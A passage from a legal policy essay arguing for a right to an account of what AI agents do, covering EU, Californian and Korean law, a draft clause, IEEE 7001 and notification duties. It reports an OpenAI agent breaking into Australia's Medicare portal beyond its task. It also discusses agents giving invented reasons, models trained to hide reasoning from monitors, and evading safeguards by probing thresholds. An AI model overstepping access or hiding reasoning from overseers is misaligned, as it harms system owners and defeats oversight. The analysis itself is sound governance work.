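*Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the standard from CK's case should also apply to Article 86. This is plausible, because the two rights have similar wording and purposes. BEUC also wants explanations to reveal breaches of the AI Act, such as a lack of human oversight or the use of biased data, so that people can complain to the authorities. That goes further than the text of Article 86, since the quality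 of a provider's training data is hardly one of the "main elements" of a decision about one person's loan.

BEUC makes a more modest proposal, which would require a deployer that thinks it owes no explanation to give a reasoned refusal within a short, fixed time. The Act currently sets no deadline for replying, so a deployer can leave a request unanswered without missing one.

### An explanation right without the logs

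Three other articles of the AI Act should produce the evidence for such explanations. Article 12 requires providers to design high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout the systems' lifetime. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26 puts the same duty on deployers. Article 26 also requires deployers to tell people when an Annex III system makes, or helps make, decisions about them.

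None of the three lets the affected person read the log. Article 86 also sets no deadline for requests, so a person who asks after seven months may find that the deployer has lawfully deleted the log.

A bigger problem for now is that, according to Mahale, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026 but the logging duty won't apply until 2 December 2027. The text in the Official Journal confirms both dates. The July regulation postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain Articles 12, 19 and 26, to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it kept the Act's general starting date. The legislators delayed the sections because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

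If a bank employee refuses a loan after consulting a high-risk credit-scoring system, the applicant can already ask why. But until December 2027, the AI Act doesn't require the system to record anything the bank could use to answer. The bank may have logs for other reasons. If it doesn't, it can still describe in general terms how it uses the system, and the applicant will struggle to show that the description doesn't fit her case.

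The right may also be weaker than its starting date suggests, because the postponed sections of Chapter III include Article 6, which classifies the systems in Annex III as high-risk. A deployer could argue that no system is legally high-risk until that article applies.

Another difficulty is that the amended Article 111 exempts operators from the Act for high-risk systems already on the market when Chapter III starts to apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The original cut-off was 2 August 2026, the day Article 86 took effect. The European Parliament and Council postponed the cut-off but not the start date of Article 86. Read literally, the new text means the deployer of a system now in use owes no explanation under the Act until somebody significantly redesigns the system after December 2027.

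A court might well reject both arguments, because together they would leave a right in force that nobody can use. Article 111 seems to have been aimed mainly at product requirements, and the recital that explains it describes a redesign as triggering the provider's duties. Until a court decides, the GDPR is the safer basis for people who can use it.

### Connected products, California and South Korea

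The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, comes closest to a right to live information. Users of connected products, such as cars and smart heating systems, can demand the data their use generates. The data holder must provide it free of charge and, where relevant and technically feasible, continuously and in real time. The Act also covers virtual assistants, but only as far as they interact with a connected product or its related services. If the woman's agent had turned off her heating, she could have demanded the data from that interaction, but the Act would not cover cancelling her insurance by email or through a website, because that involves no connected product.

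California's rules on automated decisions cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. Businesses that already use it for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. A consumer can then ask why the business used the technology, how it processed her information to produce an output about her, and how the business used that output. The business has 45 days to answer and can extend this by another 45. It may leave out trade secrets, and it doesn't have to show them to a regulator first, as it would under the procedure in CK's case.

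The significant decisions are those about financial or lending services, housing, education, employment and healthcare. The regulator dropped insurance from the list before adopting the rules. A Californian in the woman's position would therefore have to rely on the state's general privacy law, which requires larger businesses to give consumers the specific personal information they hold about them. She could use that law to get the log, but not an explanation of the decision.

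South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, states that people significantly affected by AI should be able to receive a clear and meaningful explanation of the main criteria and principles behind its output, as far as this is technically and reasonably possible. Businesses that provide "high-impact" AI, for uses such as hiring and loan screening, must have a plan for explaining the AI's results. But the Act sets no procedure or deadline for answering an individual, and the government said it would hold off on fines for at least a year. South Korea's data protection law gives people a more practical right, in force since March 2024, to demand an explanation of a fully automated decision.

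### What a human agent owes

If the woman had hired a human assistant to tidy up her subscriptions, she would have had a right in most legal systems to an account of what the assistant had done, even without any law about data or AI.

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American case law, lists an agent's duty to keep and render accounts of money and property that the agent receives or pays out for the principal. Agents must also make reasonable efforts to pass on facts that they know the principal would want. An assistant who cancelled the principal's home insurance would therefore have to tell the principal without being asked.

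Section 666 of the German Civil Code is even more relevant. It requires a person who acts on another's behalf to pass on necessary information without being asked, to report on the state of the business on request, and to render an account once the work is finished. For an AI system, the report on request corresponds to a status report and the final account to a history of what it has done.

These duties can continue after the relationship ends. In *Yasuda v Orion*, an English case from the 1990s, insurers had ended their contract with a company that had underwritten policies on their behalf. The court held that the insurers could still inspect the company's records of those transactions, including computer records. Courts may also resolve doubts against an agent who should have kept accounts and didn't.

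The woman's AI agent owes her none of this, because it is not an agent in the legal sense. A legal agent has to be a person or an organisation, because only they can have duties and pay damages for breaking them. The *Restatement* treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, so in law the woman cancelled her own policy, much as if she had clicked the wrong button.

She could try to argue that the company behind the software is her agent. The company is an organisation, so it can owe duties, and if it advertises that it will manage her subscriptions for her, she has some basis for the argument. The company would reply that it only supplied software, and its terms of service will probably support it. Even if she won, the duty to account centres on money and property, so she would get a list of what the company did on her behalf, but probably not an explanation of how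 a neural network classified her bills.

### What the woman could demand

If the woman lives in the EU, she could send several requests on Friday. The company may need weeks to answer them, so she should call her insurer first.

| What she wants | Whom she could ask | Her best legal basis | What she may still lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The log of Tuesday's task | The company that runs the agent | GDPR, right to a copy | Steps the company never recorded or has deleted |
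| Everything in the agent's memory about her | The same company | GDPR, right to a copy | Proof that the answer is complete |
| The record of the cancellation | The insurer | GDPR, right to a copy | Proof of whether she or the agent sent it |
| The reason for the cancellation | The company that runs the agent | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h), if it applies | A way to check the reason |

The last request depends on whether the cancellation was an automated decision about her. She could point out that no human approved it and that it ended a contract, which is a legal effect. The company would answer that she made the decision by giving the instruction. It could add that the GDPR's recitals describe these decisions as evaluating "personal aspects" of somebody, as a credit check does, whereas the agent only sorted her bills.

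The agent's memory might help her here. Tuesday's status report included the agent's inference from an earlier chat that she wanted to cut her monthly spending. The GDPR counts automated analysis of a person's preferences or economic situation as profiling. If the agent relied on that inference when it wrote the to-do list, the cancellation looks more like a decision based on an evaluation of her. Courts don't seem to have decided such a case yet, and a court could rule either way.

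If she won, the company would have to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. It might rerun the task and tell her that the insurance would probably have stayed off the list if the words "monthly plan" hadn't been in the email. Or it might just ask the model for a reason and forward the answer. If that reason was wrong, the answer wouldn't meet the standard, but she would have no way of knowing.

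Article 86 wouldn't help her, because Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but not an assistant that cancels a home policy. If her mortgage lender later used an automated credit check to refuse her a new loan, she would have a much stronger right to an explanation of that refusal than of the cancellation.

Under the July regulation, the EU's AI Office can demand more than she can. It can order companies to give it access to their AI systems, explain them and retain data. These powers cover most systems whose model and application come from the same company. She could complain to the office, but it enforces only the AI Act, and few of the Act's duties apply to an agent like hers.

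No law would have entitled her to the status report at 10:42 on Tuesday, when she could still have stopped the agent. These laws also don't entitle her to a log that an outsider can check for missing or altered entries, a replay of the task, or an examination of the model's internal state. The mortgage lender has even fewer rights, because the GDPR protects only human beings. It would have to rely on its loan contract with the woman.

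## How a full right could be worded and enforced

Existing law might give the woman most of her log and perhaps a reason, but she would wait weeks for them and have little means of checking either. A full right to an account would cover an agent's status, history and reasons, whatever kind of task it performs.

### The argument for a general right

The case for such a right has three premises and a conclusion:

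1. People bear the consequences of what agents do for them.
2. They can't correct what they can't see.
3. The provider can keep the record more cheaply than they can.
4. Therefore the provider should owe them an account.

The first premise can be defended against the objection that users choose to delegate, and so should accept an occasional mistake in return for the time they save. The woman wanted to save an hour, and she accepted the risk of losing a magazine she still wanted, but nobody had told her that her home insurance was at risk. The objection also doesn't apply to her mortgage lender, which didn't choose to delegate.

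The second premise is true but may matter less than it seems, because people often can't correct what they can see either. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) warn in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that better records can shift the work of checking onto users after they have lost the chance to intervene. The woman's log on Friday doesn't restore her cover for Wednesday, but it would let her buy new cover before the weekend. The objection shows that an account isn't enough by itself, so the right should also apply while a task is running, and the account should name someone who can reverse an action or repair its effects.

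One objection to the third premise is that the company that can most easily keep the log may also be the least trustworthy keeper, since the log may be evidence against it. That is a reason to add outside checks, such as publishing the log's root hash each day, but not to make the user keep the log. She couldn't record most of the text that passes between the model and its tools, because she never receives it.

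The conclusion also needs an unstated premise, that whoever can limit a harm most cheaply should have the duty to do so. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi made this idea famous in his work on accidents. Letting people who value accounts pay for an agent that gives them, as a believer in free markets might propose, wouldn't protect everyone who needs them. People rarely know that they will need a record until it is too late to start one, and the lender isn't the agent's customer at all.

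Keeping a record costs the provider little, but finding the reason for an action may take hundreds of reruns, or an expert with access to the model's weights. The argument therefore justifies a free right to status and history, and a more limited right to tested reasons.

### A model clause

The draft below makes that distinction.

| Element | Draft wording | The choice |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | Anyone who uses an agent, and any person or organisation that its action significantly affects, may request an account. | A right for users alone would be simpler but would exclude the lender. |
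| Duty-bearer | The operator must answer. Suppliers of its models and tools must give it the records it needs. | Without this, the user would have to ask each company and combine the answers. |
| Scope | The account gives the agent's status, every action it took or attempted, and the reason for any action with a significant effect. It states what evidence supports each reason. | A duty to give "the true reason" would demand something that no method can guarantee. |
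| Period | The request may concern the present or any period for which the operator must keep records. | A right limited to the latest task would hide mistakes that people discover late. |
| Deadline | The operator provides status and history immediately, and reasons within 30 days. | A month for everything would be useless while a task is running. |
| Form | The account uses plain language and links each statement to a log entry. The requester may download those entries, with proof that nobody has changed them. | Many people can't read a log, and nobody can check a summary without one. |
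| Price | Status and history are free. Reasons are free if the action caused a significant loss. Otherwise the operator may charge its costs. | Free reruns for everyone would raise the price of the service. |
| Exceptions | The operator may withhold only another person's data, trade secrets and security weaknesses, and must state that it has withheld something. | After a silent omission, an incomplete account would look complete. |
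| Retention | The operator keeps logs for 13 months, or until any dispute about them ends. | The AI Act's six months may be too short for yearly payments. |

The 13-month limit comes from EU payment law, which gives people up to that long to report an unauthorised payment. If the woman had paid for her insurance once a year, she might not have noticed the cancellation until the next renewal.

Longer retention also means storing more private material. Shi and DiFranzo suggest keeping records for different periods depending on the kind of action, and preserving selected records once a dispute begins. A lawmaker could therefore require records of payments, cancellations, deletions and messages to other people to be kept for 13 months, and records of an agent's searches for much less time. To allow replays, the longer period should also cover the text the model read before those actions.

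"Significant" is the vaguest word in the draft. The GDPR uses a similar phrase, but people shouldn't have to go to court to find out whether an agent owes them a reason. The law could add a short list of effects that always count, such as ending an insurance or housing contract, spending more than a stated sum or disclosing confidential information. The woman would then get a tested reason for losing her policy but not her magazine.

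### On one's own computer or a company's servers

Zhang's Right to History covers every action an agent takes on a person's own hardware. Zhang notes that the user is then the provider, the deployer and the overseer. But a right normally obliges somebody else, and users can't usefully demand a record from themselves. The right makes more sense as a demand on whoever writes the agent's software, who would have to include a recorder that the agent can't switch off.

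Such a right would need almost none of the clauses above. If the log is on the woman's own disk, nobody can withhold it by missing a deadline, charging a fee or claiming a trade secret. She also decides how long to keep it. But she could alter it, so her lender would have reason to doubt it. If the agent on her computer uses a model hosted by a company, the company's record of the model calls could help confirm her log.

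She needs every clause in the draft against a cloud provider, which can refuse to hand over a log that outsiders might readily believe. The owner of a local log, by contrast, can always read it but may struggle to convince anyone else that it is accurate.

### People who never used the agent

An affected person who isn't a user has three extra problems. She may not know that an agent acted, she can't tell the company which of its millions of actions she means, and the log she wants is full of somebody else's private messages.

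Shi and DiFranzo looked for solutions in 63 public documents about agents, mostly research papers. Thirty clearly showed effects on third parties, but only one clearly described a way for people to challenge an action, and that was a general paper on designing AI that people can contest, not a description of a working agent. The researchers chose the documents for their detail, and one person did the main coding. The counts also don't show what companies do privately, though a complaints procedure that the public can't find is of little use to third parties.

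They propose that affected people should have the following:

- notice that an agent acted
- an identifier for the action
- standing, which means a recognised right to challenge it
- a named party responsible for reviewing the challenge
- a remedy

The account can be short. It needs to state only the action that involved the person, the authority the agent claimed for it, the organisation responsible and a way to get it corrected.

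In the insurance case, the agent's cancellation message would carry an identifier, which the insurer would include when telling the lender that the cover had ended. The lender could then ask the operator about that one action. It would learn that an agent had cancelled the policy at 10:46 on Tuesday under a general instruction from the customer, and that nobody had approved that specific cancellation. It wouldn't see the customer's inbox or learn which television services she used to watch.

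The draft limits standing by requiring a significant effect. Without that limit, everyone who received an email from an agent could demand an investigation. A student would qualify if an agent mishandled their confidential work, but someone who received an unwanted meeting invitation wouldn't.

### Wording that somebody can test

A duty to be "transparent" is hard to enforce because nobody can say exactly when a company has broken it. The IEEE 7001 standard (originally P7001) replaces the word with a scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5 for each group of stakeholders. An assessor decides whether the system demonstrably has the property that a level requires.

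The table shows the levels for users and accident investigators. It follows the abbreviated definitions for robots that Winfield and colleagues gave in 2021, except for user level 5, which they left undefined. That entry comes from *Mind The Gap* (Schor, Norval and colleagues, 2024), a study of designers' reactions to the standard.

| Level | For users | For accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
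| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recording of the surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | An interactive version of the manual | A log of sensor inputs, commands and movements, with dates and times |
| 3 | An answer to "Why did you just do that?" | A log in a standard format that includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | An answer to "What would you do if…?" | A log that also gives the reasons for those decisions |
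| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user | Tools for displaying the log |

The investigators' levels build on one another, so a robot at level 4 also meets levels 1 to 3. The users' levels don't, so a robot could answer "why" questions without having a manual.

One of the standard's two procedures, the System Transparency Assessment, rates an existing system. Winfield and colleagues apply it to RoboTED, a fictional talking teddy bear with cameras for eyes. The bear gets levels 1 and 2 for users because it comes with a manual and an interactive online guide. It gets level 1 for the general public because it announces that it is a robot when it wakes up. It reaches level 2 for investigators only on the assumption that its makers have added a data recorder, as an earlier ethical risk assessment recommended.

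A System Transparency Specification sets the required transparency levels before anyone builds the system. In the example, a fictional company planning a robot vacuum cleaner for hospitals requires level 3 for investigators. It explains that it stopped there because the robot will have only a few behaviours and won't learn. Regulators could adopt this step for agents. An operator that didn't want to log reasons would then have to explain why before launch, before any customer had suffered a loss.

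A law that only required compliance with IEEE 7001 would achieve very little, because a system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group. A robot with a good manual would pass. The law would have to name both the group and the level, such as level 3 for users and level 4 for investigators.

Even those levels wouldn't guarantee the woman the account she wants. User level 3 covers only the most recent activity, and on Friday she is asking about a whole task from Tuesday. The investigators' levels cover the history but are meant for experts. An assessor who checks only whether the agent has a "why" function could pass an agent that invents its reasons. The standard's general definition of transparency does require truthful information, but its levels mostly describe features, and no level in the table requires proof that a log is complete or unaltered.

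A test for the draft right could read: "For any period within the retention time, a user can obtain a list of every payment, cancellation, deletion and outgoing message, and can open the log entry for each." An inspector can check this by giving an agent a known set of tasks and comparing the list with what happened.

### What the standard leaves open

The scope of the published standard (IEEE, 2022) excludes advice to designers on how to build transparency into a system, as well as the transparency of one system to another. The second exclusion matters for agents, because an insurer's website may need to identify an agent that is using it. According to Winfield and colleagues, some of the higher levels needed techniques that weren't ready to apply in 2021, including those for answering non-experts' "why" and "what if" questions. They also cite evidence that explanations can make people too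 confident in a model.

Public examples of companies rating real products against the standard are hard to find. IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* presents the standard as a tool for designers and operators, but the best evidence on whether they would use it is discouraging. In late 2021, Schor and colleagues surveyed 40 people who design or build automated systems and interviewed 22 of them. Of the 36 who answered the question, 30 agreed that designing transparency for users was important, and 23 thought it was difficult. Only 10 of the 40 expected to explain a system's most recent activity.

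In the interviews, each designer considered one user level for one of the standard's example systems, a video site that moderates content or a lender that scores applicants. Only four found the level appropriate. Half found it appropriate under certain conditions, and about a third rejected it. One software engineer, shown level 1, couldn't tell whether a design would meet it: "yes or no? Nope, can't answer that question." This is a serious criticism because the standard's main purpose is to make transparency testable.

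The sample was small, and the interviewees came largely from the researchers' networks and worked mostly in Europe. The interviews took place before IEEE published the final standard in March 2022, so it isn't surprising that nobody was using it. But 18 of the 22 interviewees didn't use any standards for the parts of a system that users see, which suggests that a voluntary standard won't spread by itself.

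### Five ways to enforce the right

| Route | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Can demand internal records and punish refusal | Has time for only a few cases |
| Independent auditor | Can examine logs in depth | Usually needs the company's cooperation |
| Test requests | Reveal omissions cheaply, from outside | Can't establish the reason for an action |
| Private claim | Can compensate the person harmed | May cost more than the loss |
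| Presumption against the company | Makes missing records expensive | Works only once somebody has brought a claim |

A regulator is the obvious choice for dealing with a company that ignores requests altogether. It is less suited to individual disputes, as CK found when the City of Vienna declined to make the credit agency explain her score any further. Auditors are better at finding gaps in a record. METR's investigators found one at OpenAI, but they relied on the company for access to its files. A law could make such access compulsory and pay auditors from a levy on the whole industry, so that they didn't depend on the company they were examining.

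Test requests need no such access. An inspector opens an ordinary account, gives the agent a task that involves a known set of services, and later asks for its history. If the company omits an action from a share *p* of its accounts, the probability that *n* independent tests all miss the problem is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one omission, an inspector needs 59 tests if 5% of accounts are incomplete and 299 if only 1% are. A consumer organisation could afford to run either number. But these figures assume that omissions occur at random. A company that edited its logs only after a customer had suffered an expensive loss would pass every test, because the inspector's invented tasks never cause such a loss.

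Private claims work best for large losses, or where a consumer organisation can combine many small ones. The claimant has to prove what happened using records the other side holds. Directive 2024/2853, the EU's new law on liability for defective products, addresses this problem. It treats software as a product and covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026.

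Suppose an agent from 2027 deletes a man's family photographs. The directive covers the destruction of data that he doesn't use for professional purposes, so he could claim compensation:

1. He presents enough facts and evidence to make his claim plausible.
2. The court orders the company to disclose the relevant evidence at its disposal. It can require a form that is easy to understand, if this is proportionate.
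3. If the company doesn't disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.
4. The company can still try to prove that it wasn't.

The claimant must also show that the defect caused the loss, although the court will presume this if the damage is typical of such a defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that it is likely that the product was defective or that the defect caused the loss.

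The woman would probably get no help from the directive. Her agent was already on the market in November 2026, and the directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial losses. The burst pipe damaged her home, but the agent caused her to lose the insurance payout, which is a purely financial loss.

The second step has a larger gap. The company must disclose evidence "at its disposal", so a company that never kept a log has nothing to disclose and can argue that the presumption doesn't apply. The man would then have to rely on the rule about excessive difficulty. On its own, the directive might encourage a cynical company to record less.

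The model right should close this gap by linking the presumption to the duty to keep records: "If the operator can't produce an entry that it had to keep, the court presumes that the entry would have supported the claimant's version of events, unless the operator proves otherwise." This resembles the older rule that courts may resolve doubts against a human agent who should have kept accounts. An honest company might lose a log in a server failure and have to pay for a mistake its agent never made. But it could produce other evidence, such as the insurer's record, and the claimant's version would have to be plausible to begin with. Of the two parties, the company is also the only one that could have kept a backup.

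### A duty to notify

None of these routes helps someone who doesn't know there is anything to ask about. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a public website that reports statistics on Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages released in the Australian parliament.

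The internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of public models, was assigned to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. Then, early on 19 June, it found a way to run commands on the Medicare server without an account or password. It read parts of the site's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file.

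| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI has documented the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |

For 83 days, a right to request an account would not have helped Services Australia. Its own systems hadn't detected the breach, as Prime Minister Anthony Albanese acknowledged in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), so it had no reason to question OpenAI. If OpenAI had deleted its records after 30 days, it might also have been unable to account for the breach later.

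OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the incident, in a review of what it described as billions of runs. It could not have met a deadline that started with the breach. The further 29 days it took to disclose the incident are much harder to defend, because it already knew. Under the GDPR, an organisation normally has 72 hours to tell the authorities about a breach of personal data it controls. The same limit, counted from the discovery on 12 August, would have required disclosure 26 days earlier.

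But the GDPR's rule wouldn't have covered a case like this one. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and Australia's defence minister said the portal held only aggregated data. A duty to notify should therefore depend on both what the agent did and the kind of data it reached: "An operator that learns that its agent has entered another party's system without permission, or has significantly harmed someone, must notify those affected within 72 hours. The notice must identify the action and explain how to request a full account."

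Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told reporters that policymakers should first consider enforcing existing laws, such as those against breaking into computers. Prosecution might deter further intrusions, but it can begin only after someone discovers one. A company that fears prosecution has a reason to stay silent, unless the law also punishes failing to report an intrusion.

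A notice must also reach somebody who will act on it. OpenAI emailed an inbox for security tips from the public, and staff found the email almost 36 hours later during a daily check. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email was sent. The duty to notify should therefore continue until the recipient confirms receipt, and large organisations should publish a contact that somebody monitors at all hours.

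For the woman, 72 hours would be far too long. The insurer replied to her agent at 10:46 on Tuesday that her cover would end at midnight. The agent's operator could have programmed it to alert her whenever it ended a contract, which would have given her 13 hours to ring the insurer.

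## Privacy, trade secrets and security

The draft right lets an operator leave trade secrets, security weaknesses and other people's data out of an account. These exceptions can be used honestly, but they are also convenient for an operator with something to hide, because the person who asked can't see what is missing and so can't tell whether an exception applies.

### Other people's data in the woman's log

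Suppose the woman shares her inbox with her brother. Tuesday's search for recurring payments would also have found his monthly bills from a therapist. Those emails would appear in both the search result in entry 2 and the text the model received in entry 3.

The log is a second copy of her brother's bills, which she could have read in the inbox. If he deletes a bill from the inbox, it will still be in the log. If she sends the log to her lender to prove what happened on Tuesday, the lender gets his bills too. Her brother may not know that an agent has read them.

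Suppose a woman asks a company for the AI system's log that records the end of her insurance, and two other entries in the log include a man's bills. Protecting his privacy doesn't justify withholding the whole log. The company can black out his emails and send her the rest.

Even this loses some accuracy. If the therapist also called his sessions a "monthly plan", that may have made the model more likely to misread the insurer's email, and nobody could see this in the redacted log or test it with a replay. The company therefore has to keep the original log for anyone who investigates the dispute.

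### Twenty million conversations

If original records are kept, thieves can steal them and courts can order their disclosure. A thief who broke in would find roughly 13 times as much under the draft right's 13-month limit as under a 30-day limit. The logs would also put in one place information that had been spread across separate inboxes, banks and insurers.

The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI shows what a court can do with such a store. The Times sued in December 2023, and other news organisations brought similar cases. One question was how often ChatGPT repeated their articles to users, and the evidence was in the conversations of people uninvolved in the dispute.

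In January 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang turned down a request that OpenAI preserve everything. On 13 May, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Wang, 2025), she ordered the company to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete from then on, even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it. According to Willison's *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*, the order also covered temporary chats and the outputs of paying API customers, which OpenAI had been keeping for 30 days. For a time OpenAI could not keep its promise to users about deletion, but it has since restored their control over it.

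The parties also fought over how many conversations the news organisations could see. The news organisations first demanded 1.4 billion, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*. They later asked for a sample of 120 million and accepted 20 million as a first step (News Plaintiffs, 2026). The smaller sample covered December 2022 to November 2024 and left out temporary, deleted and Enterprise chats, according to the law firm Anderson Kill.

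OpenAI then offered to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the news organisations. Wang rejected this and in November 2025 ordered the company to produce all 20 million, with identifying details removed. In a letter of 14 November, OpenAI (2025) replied that removing these details was technically complicated and that rushing the work would increase the risk to users' privacy. In December OpenAI (2025) argued to the district judge, Sidney Stein, that the scale of the disclosure was wholly disproportionate. Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026). In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before the company introduced a filter against repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s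 Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

The court tried to protect the users. OpenAI removed or masked personal details and set access controls to stop the Times from copying or printing irrelevant data. But a conversation can identify someone without containing a name if it mentions, for instance, a small town, an unusual job and a rare illness. The opinion piece *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* argues that people can link much of almost any "anonymized" dataset back to individuals with a little work, which is too sweeping as a general rule. An agent's log would be especially hard to anonymize, though, because a few dated payments can be enough to identify someone.

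Redaction can also go too far. In December 2025 OpenAI delivered the sample with more than 19 billion redactions, made with an AI tool. Wang put the number of conversations at 15.4 million, which works out to about 1,200 redactions each on average. She called the data "unusable". OpenAI delivered a less redacted version on 22 January.

Wang accepted that OpenAI's concern for its users' privacy in the Times case was sincere, and it was reasonable because strangers wanted to read their conversations. That concern is a much weaker reason to refuse a user who asks for her own log, since the privacy at stake is hers.

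### Why providers hide a model's reasoning

A developer's rivals can send its model many difficult questions, collect the chains of thought it writes, and train their own models to produce similar text. Developers call this distillation. The reasoning is better training material than the answers alone because it contains the intermediate steps.

When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, it hid the full text of the model's reasoning. Its stated reasons included competitive advantage and wanting to monitor the reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. If developers trained a model to make its reasoning presentable to customers, the model might learn to leave out what a monitor looks for. The second reason has some merit, since hiding the text can make it more informative for an investigator.

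According to their 2025 developer documentation, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offered summaries of their models' reasoning. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights, returned the full text of the reasoning. These arrangements can change with each new model, but in late 2026 many users of closed models still see only a summary.

A summary of a model's reasoning can omit its most important sentence. Suppose the model wrote this before it made Tuesday's to-do list, "The fourth item may be home insurance. Cancelling it could be serious, but the instructions are to ask few questions." A summary might read, "Reviewed recurring payments and chose four to cancel." That summary is accurate, but it doesn't show that the model had noted the danger or that the operator's own instruction may have discouraged it from asking. The company would have good reason to prefer the summary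 to the full text.

Shi and DiFranzo warn that a compressed summary may omit the evidence someone needs to challenge a decision. They also warn that a user may approve a step before the agent takes it based on a summary that leaves out the affected accounts or the agent's uncertainty. If another model writes the summary, it can introduce its own mistakes, as METR's analysis agents did.

Fear of distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's outputs, doesn't justify withholding the log of actions. A rival would learn almost nothing about how to build a model from the fact that an agent emailed an insurer and quoted a policy number. The reasoning from one user's task wouldn't be much use as training material either. But a provider can't easily tell that user from a rival that has opened thousands of accounts, so giving the full reasoning to anyone who asks would let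 the rival collect it in bulk.

A narrower right avoids most of this problem. The provider could keep the full reasoning and, when a user disputes a particular action, show it to an independent expert or a court under a procedure like the one in CK's case. OpenAI has already let METR's investigators read this kind of reasoning. The woman would have to trust the expert's reading of the reasoning, which is still only the system's self-report.

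### When an account would help an attacker

An agent's log can contain passwords, access keys and the one-time codes that websites send by email. Anyone who obtains the log could use any that still work. Shi and DiFranzo note that detailed logs can expose credentials even to developers and auditors who don't need them.

An account can also reveal how a safeguard works. If it lists the exact words that caused a safety check to block a request, the next person can avoid those words. Suppose a bank's agent tries to prevent fraud by holding any first payment of more than €600 to a new recipient. A customer whose payment it held deserves a reason, but if the bank gives the exact rule, a thief with access to someone's bank account can avoid the check by sending a smaller amount.

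However, secrecy protects the rule less than it seems to. A thief who knows only that the limit lies between €0 and €1,000 can try €500, then €250 or €750, and keep halving the range. After ten attempts, the thief knows the limit to within about €1, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The bank can protect the rule more effectively by restricting the number of attempts. It can then safely tell the honest customer that it held the payment because the recipient was new and the amount was high, and offer a staff review.

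"Security reasons" alone is a poor answer, because a customer flagged by mistake can't correct the mistake without knowing at least what kind of activity triggered the flag. The ChatGPT customers who complained about downgraded models received much the same reply.

Many security reasons for withholding information are also temporary. A stolen password is harmless once the owner has changed it, and a description of a weakness does little damage after the company has fixed it. An operator that withholds something for security should therefore set a date to reconsider.

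### How to withhold a part without losing the rest

The first remedy is redaction, which works best in two stages:

1. When the software writes an entry, it replaces every password and access key with a placeholder. The placeholder can be a code calculated from the credential and a secret key, so that an investigator can see whether two steps used the same credential without learning what it was.
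2. When somebody requests the log, the operator removes other people's data and any trade secrets from the copy. It replaces each item with a label such as "three emails, another person's data".

The labels let the woman see where something is missing and challenge the removal. Redaction makes the account less complete, and can make it less accurate if the removed text influenced the model. Automatic redaction sometimes misses private details or removes harmless text, so an operator should check samples by hand for both errors.

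A second remedy is to give different people different views of the same log. Winfield and colleagues' draft standard sets separate levels of transparency for each group. They expected that safety certifiers might need a system's source code, while lawyers and expert witnesses would use what the other groups received and perhaps the maker's ethical risk assessment. Shi and DiFranzo apply a similar idea to agents. The first two rows of the table below follow their proposal, which has no separate view for courts.

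| View | What it contains | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| User | Actions with consequences, and the current state of affairs | She can't check the parts she doesn't see |
| Auditor | Versions of the model and of the operator's rules, the agent's permissions, approvals and any overrides | The user has to trust the auditor |
| Court | Whatever the dispute requires, including full reasoning and unredacted text | It comes late, and only to people who can bring a case |

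Every view should use the same identifier for the same action, so that an explanation given months later still refers to the original event. Otherwise the company could give the woman and the auditor different versions of the cancellation without either of them noticing.

Users can also hold their own copies, which lets the company keep less:

1. When a task ends, the company encrypts the log so that only the user can open it, and sends it to her.
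2. It publishes the log's root hash.
3. After a short period, such as 30 days, it deletes its own copy.
4. If a dispute arises later, she produces her copy, and anyone can check it against the published hash.

A thief who broke into the company would then find only a month of logs. But the record disappears if she loses her copy, and she can decline to produce it when it would hurt her case. Her lender couldn't get it from the company. The company could also send her the AI system's hidden reasoning in a form that she can store but only the company can decrypt, on a court's order. OpenAI and Anthropic were already returning encrypted reasoning to some developers in 2025, so that the developers' software could send it back with the next request.

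Finally, an inclusion proof lets the lender confirm that entry 7 belongs to the published log without seeing the other entries. However, the proof contains the hash of entry 8, and if that entry is a short, predictable message, someone could work out its text by hashing every likely wording until one matched. To prevent this, the software should add a long random number to each entry before hashing it, and disclose the number only with the entry.

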